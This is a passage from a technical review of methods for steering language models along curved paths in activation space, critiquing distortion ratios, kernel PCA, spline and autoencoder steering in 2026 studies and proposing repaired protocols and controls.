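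Testing this would take more than four concepts. Even if the ratio were unrelated to the benefit of nonlinear steering, the two would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four concepts in the same order, so a perfect match would be only modest evidence.

Comparing individual pairs could supply more data. *PersonaManifold* (2026) computes the ratio of geodesic to Euclidean distance for pairs of personas and calls it a reliable indicator of where a curved steering path will help. The straight line crosses regions where no persona lies when the ratio is high, while the curved and straight paths nearly coincide when it is low.

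If both distances are measured in activation space, their ratio limits how far the path can stray from the chord between its ends. A path 1% longer than the chord is never further from it than about 7% of the chord's length. The distortion ratio of Raval and colleagues sets no such limit, because its denominator is a distance in a different space. On the unit circle, for example, it stays at 1 however far the path bends away from the chord. The usefulness of a pairwise ratio in *PersonaManifold* therefore supports comparing geodesics with Euclidean distances in general, but not the particular ratio Raval and colleagues used in March 2026.

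A second possible reply is that steering does not need a true manifold. In their later paper, Oozeer and colleagues claim only that one can learn a useful low-dimensional approximation, and that interventions which follow it change behaviour more smoothly. They explicitly do not claim that a smooth, low-dimensional activation manifold exists, and they describe their data as "finite and clustered". Steering experiments can test their weaker claim directly, without any distortion ratio.

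Unlike a plain VAE, the later method by Oozeer and colleagues also trains the encoder so that the straight-line distance between two latent codes reproduces a chosen target distance. The target can be a distance based on random walks between neighbouring activation vectors, or the difference between the language model's output distributions.

### A repaired protocol

Most of these problems have simple remedies. The most important change is to divide by the chord in activation space instead of the distance in latent space. For decoder $m$, let $z_i^m$ be the code of activation vector $i$ and $L_m$ the length of the geodesic under that decoder's own metric. The repaired ratio is

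$$r_m(i,j) = \frac{L_m(z_i^m, z_j^m)}{\lVert f_m(z_i^m) - f_m(z_j^m)\rVert} \geq 1.$$

Both lengths are now in the same units, so doubling all activations leaves their ratio unchanged. Both are also identifiable under the assumptions that make geodesic distances identifiable. The ratio is close to 1 for nearby points on any smooth surface. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) relies on the same fact to approximate the squared geodesic distance by the squared distance between decoded points.

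| Example | Distortion ratio of March 2026 | Geodesic divided by chord |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, $f(z) = 5z$ | 5 | 1 |
| Half of a circle of radius 1 | 1 | 1 to 1.57 |
| Two groups on a straight line | 7.4 between groups, 1.7 in the example within one | 1 |
| Flat sheet, two VAEs a quarter-turn apart | 2.24 for every pair | 1 in each VAE |

For comparison, the repaired ratio averaged over random pairs is 1.17 for a circle and $\pi - 2 \approx 1.14$ for the surface of a ball. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle, the average is 1.19. The ratio for any single pair on a circle or a ball can't exceed 1.57. A ratio "far above 1" would therefore require a surface much more folded than a ball, or a path that has to go around a hole. Even a strongly curved concept could have a modest average ratio, so the measurement has to be precise enough to distinguish 1.2 from 1.

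The full protocol could run as follows:

1. **Fill the gap.** Keep responses with trait scores between 20 and 90 as well as the extremes. The generation pipeline already assigns the scores, so this mainly requires new instructions and a different filter.
2. **Keep coordinates consistent.** Train one encoder with several decoders. Alternatively, train complete VAEs and compute each geodesic and chord within a single VAE, then compare only the resulting ratios.
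3. **Compute two lengths.** With a shared encoder, find geodesics under the mean decoder and under the expected metric, and divide both lengths by the mean decoder's chord. The second ratio is never smaller than the first, and the difference reflects disagreement.
4. **Fit flat controls.** Run the same pipeline on synthetic data that are flat by construction, and fit probabilistic PCA to the real data.
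5. **Refit.** Repeat everything with new random starts and with resampled prompts.

The second and third steps also need numerical checks. The researcher should double the number of points on each path until its length stops changing. It is best to leave out the term $\varepsilon I$, or at least to vary it. Oozeer and colleagues build such a term into their metric, which would otherwise assign zero length to most directions in activation space. A decoder's metric needs the term only if the VAE has stopped using a latent coordinate, and then it is better to remove the coordinate.

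### What the controls have to rule out

Probabilistic PCA fits a flat sheet, so its geodesics are chords and its repaired ratio is exactly 1. It is mainly useful as a benchmark for reconstruction. If a VAE with five latent coordinates reconstructs held-out activation vectors no better than a flat sheet with five coordinates, there is no evidence that the sheet should bend, whatever ratio the VAE gives. Probabilistic PCA also shows how much of the original distortion ratio came from scale, because its slope along each latent axis is found by subtracting the noise variance from the variance in that direction and taking the square root.

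A flexible decoder can produce curves even when the data are flat, as in the example where small errors in 2,048 entries raised the length from 1 to 2.47. The synthetic controls measure this effect by training the same VAEs on as many synthetic vectors as there are real ones, drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real data. Any ratio above 1 on the synthetic vectors is an artefact of the fitting procedure, so only the amount by which the real data's ratio exceeds the control's can count as evidence of a bend.

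A single Gaussian is too weak a control for contrastive data because it lacks the gap between the two groups. Two Gaussians with the groups' means and covariances would reproduce that gap. If real activations and the two-Gaussian control both give a ratio of 1.4, the gap and the fitting procedure explain the whole result.

The protocol also needs a positive control to show that it can detect a bend. The weekday vectors are a good candidate, because Engels and colleagues found their circle without a VAE. If the protocol works, it should return an average ratio of about 1.19 for the seven days. A fit that leaves a gap between Sunday and Monday would be easy to recognise, because it would give those two days a ratio of 6.2. One such pair can distort the average, which is a reason to report the median and the full distribution too.

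### Uncertainty of the ratio itself

The standard error of an average over 500 pairs reflects only the choice of pairs, not the variation from refitting the VAEs or writing different prompts. If the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the pairs are independent, the standard error is about 0.02, which can make the average look more precise than it is.

Prompts should be resampled in whole subtopics, because questions within a subtopic resemble one another, and vectors from the same question resemble one another even more. The power-seeking questions cover 12 topics with 12 subtopics each, and each of the 144 subtopics has about 14 questions. Resampling the 8,268 rows individually would keep at least one row from almost every question, which would make the fitted surface look more stable than it is. Resampling subtopics leaves out about 37% of them each time, so it tests more realistically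 whether the surface depends on the particular questions.

Training several random starts on each resample separates the two sources of variation. Differences between random starts on the same prompts come from the fitting procedure, and further differences between resamples come from the choice of prompts. The controls should go through the same procedure. Suppose the median ratio is 1.30 for power-seeking and 1.22 for the two-Gaussian control, and refitting changes each by about 0.05. The difference of 0.08 then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a single fit of each could not establish a bend. If refitting changed each ratio by only 0.01, the same difference would be strong evidence that a straight two-group model is inadequate.

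Ten resamples, each with ten random starts, require 100 fits for the real data and another 100 for each control. Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a VAE for a few thousand vectors is a small network and Raval and colleagues ran all their experiments on partitions of Nvidia A100 graphics processors. The new prompts would probably take more work, because a response with a humour score of 50 has to be moderately funny without also being moderately long.

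## Does following the learned geometry improve steering, 2026

A curve fitted to activation vectors is useful for control only if moving along it changes a language model's output more strongly or more smoothly than moving in a straight line. A fair test uses the same end points for both paths and replaces the same part of the activation vector in both interventions, so that only the route differs. Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from tests in which the two interventions replace different parts of the vector.

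### Kernel PCA and the residual step

Raval and colleagues use their VAE ensemble only to measure distortion. Their steering method, Curveball, uses polynomial kernel PCA, which they fit separately. A gain from Curveball would therefore not show that the VAEs learned the right surfaces.

Kernel PCA is ordinary PCA on an extended list of features. For a vector with two entries, a polynomial kernel of degree 2 corresponds to the list

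$$\left(1,\ \sqrt2\,x_1,\ \sqrt2\,x_2,\ x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2\right).$$

The inner product of two such lists equals $k(x,y) = (x^\top y + 1)^2$, so the computer never has to write them out. For the 2,048 entries of an activation vector in Llama-3.2-1B, the list would have 2.1 million terms. Kernel PCA needs only the table of kernel values between training vectors. Raval and colleagues use degree 2 or 3 and keep 20 components. For each generated token, Curveball then takes four steps:

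1. Convert the current activation vector $a$ into its 20 kernel coordinates $\phi(a)$.
2. Map these coordinates back to an approximate activation vector, and store the difference $r = a - \phi^{-1}(\phi(a))$, the residual.
3. Move the coordinates a distance $\alpha$ along $\hat z$, the normalised difference between the class means.
4. Map the result back and add the residual: $\phi^{-1}(\phi(a) + \alpha\hat z) + r$.

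The residual contains everything the 20 components miss. It also guarantees that the method leaves the vector unchanged at $\alpha = 0$, even if the map back is poor. But the residual keeps the same direction even where the surface's orientation changes. On a circle of radius 1, the point $(1.1, 0)$ has the residual $(0.1, 0)$, which points outwards. After a quarter-turn, the same residual points along the circle, so adding it to $(0,1)$ gives $(0.1, 1)$, which is only 0.005 outside the circle.

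The map back has to be approximate, because most points in the larger feature space do not correspond to any activation vector. In the circle example, if PCA keeps all the components, the vector whose feature list is closest to the midpoint between the lists of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, the middle of the straight chord. The polynomial kernel therefore does not bend the path by itself. Any bend comes from dropping components or from the approximate inverse, which is fitted to the training vectors.

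### Spheres with known curvature

Raval and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data. They placed two classes on separate patches of a sphere with radius $10/\kappa$, mapped the points into 512 dimensions with a random linear map and added slight noise. For curvature $\kappa$ below 2, linear steering and Curveball performed similarly. Above about 8, linear steering pushed points far from the data. Above 10, Curveball deviated from the surface about a third as much as linear steering did. In 72.9% of all combinations of curvature and steering strength, Curveball came about as close to the centre of the target class as linear steering did, or closer.

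These results do not isolate the effect of curvature, because a sphere with higher curvature is also smaller. At $\kappa = 20$ the radius is 0.5, and the steering strength ranges up to 20. Unless the random map stretches the data, a linear step can be 20 times the sphere's diameter. A step that long would overshoot just as badly if the data lay on two small flat patches.

Curveball cannot overshoot in the same way. On the synthetic data, its inverse returns a weighted average of training points, so the reconstructed point stays within their range however large $\alpha$ becomes. Deviation is measured as the average distance to the nearest training points, which also favours such averages. A control with flat patches of matching size would show how much of the advantage depends on curvature.

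### Results on two language models

For the four behavioural attributes, the table shows the reported rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For the four traits, it shows the rise in a score out of 100 assigned by a language model judge.

| Attribute | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
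| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in ten of the 16 comparisons, worse in five, and tied in one. Its advantage is clearest for behavioural choices. On Llama's open-ended traits, linear steering raised the score by 49 points on average and Curveball by 28, so the abstract's claim that Curveball "consistently outperforms" linear steering is too strong.

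Some of the largest increases need checking. A rise of 93.4 points is possible only if Phi chose the corrigible option less than 7% of the time before steering. That would be surprising for a choice between two options, unless Phi normally begins its answer with something other than the option's letter. In that case, steering could raise the score partly by making Phi answer with just the letter. Reporting the probability of the other letter too would show whether this happened. An average rise of 100 in the rudeness score is possible only if every unsteered response scored 0 and every steered response scored 100.

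The two methods' steering strengths are also not comparable, because $\alpha$ measures distance in activation space for linear steering and in kernel coordinates for Curveball. Linear steering changed none of the four behaviours on Phi by more than 3 points. This could mean that straight directions do not work there, or that the steps were too short. Comparing the methods at equal displacement, or at equal loss of fluency, would distinguish between them.

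### Does distortion predict the gain?

Raval and colleagues link Curveball's advantage to higher curvature, but they report no correlation between a concept's distortion and its steering gain, and they measured distortion for only four concepts. Corrigibility is the hardest case for the claim, because linear steering did better by 4 points on Llama, while Curveball did better by 91 points on Phi. Distortion would have to differ sharply between the two models to explain both results.

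They propose another diagnostic, which compares the length of Curveball's step in activation space for each training vector with the distance to that vector's partner from the other class. In Llama, the rank correlation between the two is 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking, and Curveball outperformed linear steering on all three. The correlation is −0.42 for corrigibility, where Curveball did worse. But it is also positive for rudeness, at 0.14, although linear steering did better there by 60 points, so the diagnostic fails for Curveball's largest loss in the table.

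Their analysis of corrigibility in Llama suggests an explanation for Curveball's advantage that does not need curvature. They grouped the activation vectors of one class into clusters and computed a steering direction for each. These directions differed considerably from the overall direction and from one another. Several flat clusters would produce this pattern too. Linear steering with a separate direction for each cluster would test whether the advantage comes from curvature or from treating different groups of prompts differently. However, linear steering outperformed Curveball on corrigibility, so this example does not fit either explanation well.

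### Splines through class averages

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, studies concepts whose order is known. In the main tasks, the model must name the day, month, letter or age that comes a given number of steps after another. For each answer, the researchers average the activations of all prompts with that answer, using layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and the top 64 principal components. They then draw a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the averages. The curve is a closed loop for days and months and open for letters and ages.

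They fit a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a probability distribution over the concept's values, with one extra bin for everything else. They compare distributions with the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left\lVert\sqrt p - \sqrt q\right\rVert.$$

The distance between certainty of Monday and certainty of Tuesday is 1, and the distance between certainty of Monday and an even split between the two days is 0.54.

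Wurgaft and colleagues first correlate distances along the activation curve with distances along the output curve. Next, they steer from one average to another along the spline or along a straight line, and measure how far the outputs stray from the output curve. This measure, called the energy, sums the Bhattacharyya distance, $-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, between the output and the nearest point on the output curve at each of 50 steps. Finally, they choose a path along the output curve and search for activation vectors that would produce it.

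| Task | Prompts | Correlation with output distances, spline / straight | Energy, spline / straight | Fit of searched path to spline ($R^2$), searched / straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 84 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 48 | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 909 | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

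Spline steering lowered the energy by a factor of 2.8 on average. Probability moved along the spline from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, whereas on straight lines it tended to jump between distant values.

The correlations of 0.999 are less informative than they look. For letters and ages, the researchers supply the order of the averages, and the length along any curve that visits points in a fixed order grows with the number of steps. If the 91 age averages were random points in 64 dimensions, neighbouring averages would all be about equally far apart, with a spread of about 9%, and length along the curve would still correlate with the difference in age at about 0.999. Any evenly spaced output curve would then match it. For days and months, the order comes from the angle of the averages in the first two principal components, so those correlations are better evidence.

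The search for activation paths is a stronger test, because it starts from a straight line and uses no information about the spline. In all four tasks, the resulting paths follow the spline more closely than the straight line does. However, the $R^2$ score ignores movement in directions the spline does not use, so a path could be far from the spline in those directions and still score highly.

The steering comparison has a different problem, because the two methods replace different parts of the activation vector. Spline steering changes only the top 64 components and keeps the rest of the prompt's vector. Linear steering replaces all 4,096 entries, so it also overwrites information about the prompt that is unrelated to the answer. Some of the energy difference may therefore come from what each method preserves.

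The results extend to concepts with two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the cells of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model long random walks on it. Distances along the fitted activation surface correlated with output distances at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight lines. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed either the row or the column and left the other nearly unchanged. In a similar experiment on a small video model, the correlations were 0.99 along the surface and 0.06 for straight lines. But that experiment computed the "output" distribution from the activation vector's distance to each class average, so part of the correlation follows from how the output was defined.

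### Flat, density-based and output-based metrics

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the three kinds of path as geodesics under three metrics on activation space:

$$G_I = I, \qquad G_E(h) = \frac{1}{\alpha\,e^{-E(h)} + \beta}\,I, \qquad G_F(h) = J_F^\top g_y J_F + \epsilon I.$$

Straight lines are shortest under the flat metric $G_I$. In the density-based metric $G_E$, the term $e^{-E(h)}$ is large where activation vectors are common. If this term equals 1 on the data and 0 far away, with $\alpha = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.01$, a step far from the data counts as ten times as long as the same step on the data. In the output-based metric $G_F$, $J_F$ is the Jacobian of the rest of the network, which maps the activation vector to the output distribution, and $g_y$ measures distances between outputs, so a step is long if it changes the output a lot.

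Spline steering moves directly along the fitted curve, without computing $G_E$. The claim that this path matches the one $G_E$ favours assumes that activation vectors are common all along the curve. That is doubtful for weekdays, because Gupta and colleagues found seven separate clusters. If the activations are clustered, density is also low between Monday and Tuesday, so $G_E$ would penalise parts of the spline too.

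### An encoder trained on output distances

Oozeer and colleagues replace the hand-ordered spline with a geometry-aware autoencoder. The following loss trains its encoder $\varphi$ to match latent distances to the target distances $d_{ij}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\left[\left(\lVert\varphi(h_i)-\varphi(h_j)\rVert - d_{ij}\right)^2 e^{-0.1\,d_{ij}}\right].$$

In the main version, $d_{ij}$ is the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for prompts $i$ and $j$. The exponential factor is meant to emphasise nearby pairs, but Hellinger distances never exceed 1, so the factor only varies between 1 and 0.90 and has little effect. A reconstruction loss trains the decoder, and a third loss compares individual points with the square roots of the output probabilities. The latent space has one coordinate per class, so 7 for weekdays and 91 for ages. Training needs a list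 of the relevant tokens, but not a label for each prompt or an ordering of the classes.

The encoder defines a metric on activation space, $J_\varphi^\top J_\varphi + \epsilon I$. To steer, Oozeer and colleagues start from the straight line between two class averages and adjust the points in between until the path is as short as possible under this metric. They use the same four tasks. In the table, lower energy means more natural outputs along the path.

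| Task | Energy, linear | Energy, spline | Energy, autoencoder | Target probability at the end, baselines / autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.0085 | 0.049 / 0.202 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.128 / 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.060 / 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.138 / 0.785 |

The autoencoder has the lowest energy on weekdays and months and the highest on letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the baselines look natural on the larger tasks because they hardly move the model. But the spline visited 95% of the intermediate ages and the autoencoder only 14%, so the autoencoder's path does not follow the order of the ages.

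The target probabilities cannot be evidence about geometry, because every path ends at the average of the target class, whichever metric is used. The autoencoder method inserts all 4,096 entries of that average, while the linear and spline baselines insert only its top 64 principal components and leave the rest of the prompt's vector in place. These two baselines therefore have identical target probabilities on every task. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder method's advantage comes partly from an architectural choice, but at the end point the insertion rule explains all of it.

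The same rule may explain much of the energy difference. For weekdays, the most likely next token was a weekday at only 4 to 5% of the points on the baseline paths, compared with 100% for the autoencoder. Oozeer and colleagues list the missing control, a straight line that replaces the whole vector, as future work.

Wurgaft and colleagues steered linearly that way. Their energies are sums over 50 points, so dividing by 50 gives 0.019 for weekdays and 0.022 for months. Oozeer and colleagues define the energy as an integral from 0 to 1, which amounts to an average. If they computed it as defined, the autoencoder does better than this straight line on weekdays (0.0085) and worse on months (0.046). The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison shows only that the control could change the conclusion.

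When linear and spline paths both replace the same 64 components, the spline has no consistent advantage. Its energy is slightly lower on weekdays and letters and slightly higher on months and ages. This is the fairest comparison of paths in these studies, but the baselines steered so weakly on weekdays that a difference may have been hard to detect.

### Versions with no effect

Oozeer and colleagues also trained encoders using only distances between activation vectors, which they derived from random walks between neighbouring vectors (the PHATE method). These encoders worked within the top 64 principal components and gave practically the same results as linear steering.

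Encoders trained on output distances within the same 64 components also had no effect on weekdays, so the results do not show that activation distances are useless or that output distances are what matters. The successful version differs from these encoders in its input, its latent dimension and the part of the vector it replaces, and the experiments do not show which change was responsible.

For weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also computed the output-based metric $G_F$ exactly, by differentiating through the last few layers. This took about 3 minutes per pair, compared with 30 seconds for the encoder. The two paths differed by 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, and all four reported scores agreed. They take this as proof that the encoder is a faithful substitute, but both searches start from the same straight line, and two paths that barely moved from it would agree equally well.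 Measuring how far each path moved from that line would show whether this explains the agreement.

### What it costs to leave the surface

The glossary in the paper by Oozeer and colleagues explains why the encoder metric should keep paths near the data. The encoder strongly compresses directions that leave the surface, and moving in those directions is therefore "expensive". The mathematics gives the opposite result. The squared length of a small step $\Delta$ is

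$$\lVert J_\varphi\Delta\rVert^2 + \epsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

If the encoder compresses a direction, $J_\varphi\Delta$ is close to zero and only the $\epsilon$ term remains. A later part of the same paper states this correctly. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the default for the exact output-based metric, a unit step in such a direction has length 0.03. The weekday encoder has seven outputs, so at every point unit steps are this short in at least 4,089 of the 4,096 directions.

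For example, the data might lie on the upper half of a circle of radius 1, and the encoder might report only horizontal position. Under the encoder's metric, any path that moves steadily from the left end to the right end has length 2, apart from the $\epsilon$ term. That term favours the path with the least ordinary length, which is the diameter. The geodesic therefore leaves the data, even though the encoder gives every point on the half-circle its own code.

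One can also defend a metric that assigns little length to steps that do not change the output, because a researcher who cares only about the output has no reason to avoid them. The exact metric $G_F$ is based on this reasoning and is computed from the real network at every point. A learned encoder is trained only on natural activation vectors, so its slopes away from them are extrapolations. Both $G_F$ and the encoder's metric ignore effects that do not change the next-token probabilities of the chosen tokens, such as a change in the content of a later sentence.

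With a decoder metric, the path instead runs through latent space, so every decoded point lies on the fitted surface. The path can still cross a gap in the data, where disagreement between ensemble members makes the path longer.

| Metric | A step off the surface | A gap in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | same length as any other step | no extra length |
| Density-based | long where vectors are rare | long |
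| Output-based or encoder | nearly zero if the output or code stays the same | depends on the slope there |
| Decoder, several members | impossible | long if the members disagree |

An ensemble of encoders would solve only part of the problem. Averaging their metrics is safe even if their latent coordinates are rotated relative to one another, because a rotation leaves $J_\varphi^\top J_\varphi$ unchanged. This avoids the mismatch that affects independently trained VAEs. But ten weekday encoders with seven outputs each can be sensitive to at most 70 directions at any point, which leaves over 4,000 directions in which movement adds little or no length under the averaged metric.

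A steering method based on decoders would need something like Curveball's residual step, because replacing an activation vector with a point on the surface discards the parts of the vector that the surface doesn't capture. None of these studies steers along the geodesics of a decoder ensemble.

### Uncertainty about the fitted path

Of the three steering studies, only the one by Raval and colleagues includes epistemic uncertainty, and only in its distortion measurement. The Curveball path comes from a single kernel PCA fit.

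Wurgaft and colleagues report standard errors over pairs of concept values, which do not measure uncertainty about the spline. The spline passes through every average, including those based on very few prompts. Each weekday average uses seven prompts, and each letter average uses about two. With two prompts, the standard error of an average is 71% of the standard deviation of single vectors. Small errors add up across 64 dimensions, so if each coordinate of each average is randomly off by 0.1, a straight segment of length 1 between two averages becomes about 1.5 long. Resampling the prompts and refitting the spline would show which bends are reproducible and would take very little compute.

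Oozeer and colleagues trained one encoder per task from a single random start. They repeated the evaluation with the same encoder, so the repeats do not show whether a new encoder would find the same path. Their $t$-statistic of −34 for weekdays likewise reflects only variation between the 21 pairs of days.

The weekday data contain 1,029 prompts but only 49 distinct facts, each in 21 phrasings. The validation set has 206 prompts, which is not a multiple of 21, so at least one fact must appear in both the training and validation sets. If the split was random, nearly all the facts appear in both. A low validation loss then shows that the encoder works on new phrasings of facts it was trained on, but not whether it works on new facts. Leaving out whole facts and training several encoders on the rest would measure uncertainty about the geometry more directly.

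### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A simpler check asks whether a steered vector is close to vectors the network produces naturally. Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, use such a test on models that answer questions about images. They collect a bank $S$ of activation vectors from normal operation and compute the average distance from a vector $h$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the bank:

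$$d_k(h; S) = \frac1k\sum_{s\,\in\,\mathrm{NN}_k(h;S)}\lVert h-s\rVert.$$

They count a modified vector as having left the surface if its score is above a threshold, which they set so that only a small chosen fraction of the bank's own vectors score above it. Computing the threshold requires excluding each vector from its own neighbours, because its distance of zero to itself would make the threshold too low.

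Zhuang and colleagues apply the test to contrastive decoding, a method that tries to reduce invented objects by moving away from the model's response to a distorted image. The score rose as this shift grew. On questions about which objects an image contains, contrastive decoding lowered the accuracy of LLaVA v1.5 7B from 88.9% to 87.6% when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 80.2% to 78.6% when they were chosen to mislead. On the misleading questions, however, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 8B from 80.0% to 81.4%. The decline in LLaVA fits the idea that leaving the surface does harm, but the experiment does not separate the effect of distance from the shift's other effects.

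The paper's own correction method removes part of the activation vector that resembles the model's state without an image, and removes more when the next-token probabilities are spread out. It does not use the neighbour distance. "Uncertainty-aware" in the title refers to the entropy of the next-token probabilities. This entropy can be high, for example when a story could continue in many ways, even if the geometry of the activations is known exactly.

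Neighbour distances are a rough substitute for epistemic uncertainty about a surface. As with disagreement between decoders, a large score may only mean that the right prompts are missing. Neighbour distances also make averages look too typical, which matters because the steering methods here often move towards averages. If vectors have 4,096 independent entries with a standard deviation of 1, two random vectors are about 90 apart, but the average of all vectors is only about 64 from any of them. The average therefore looks closer to the data than real vectors do, even though it is untypical. The same happens under the diffusion loss of Luo and colleagues.

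The midpoint between two class averages can pass for the same reason. In this example, the midpoint's distance to the data exceeds 90 only if the class averages are more than 128 apart. A test that flags only large distances would therefore miss many straight paths between classes. Measuring distance only in the few directions that separate the classes would make the test more sensitive, because scatter in the other directions would no longer hide the gap.
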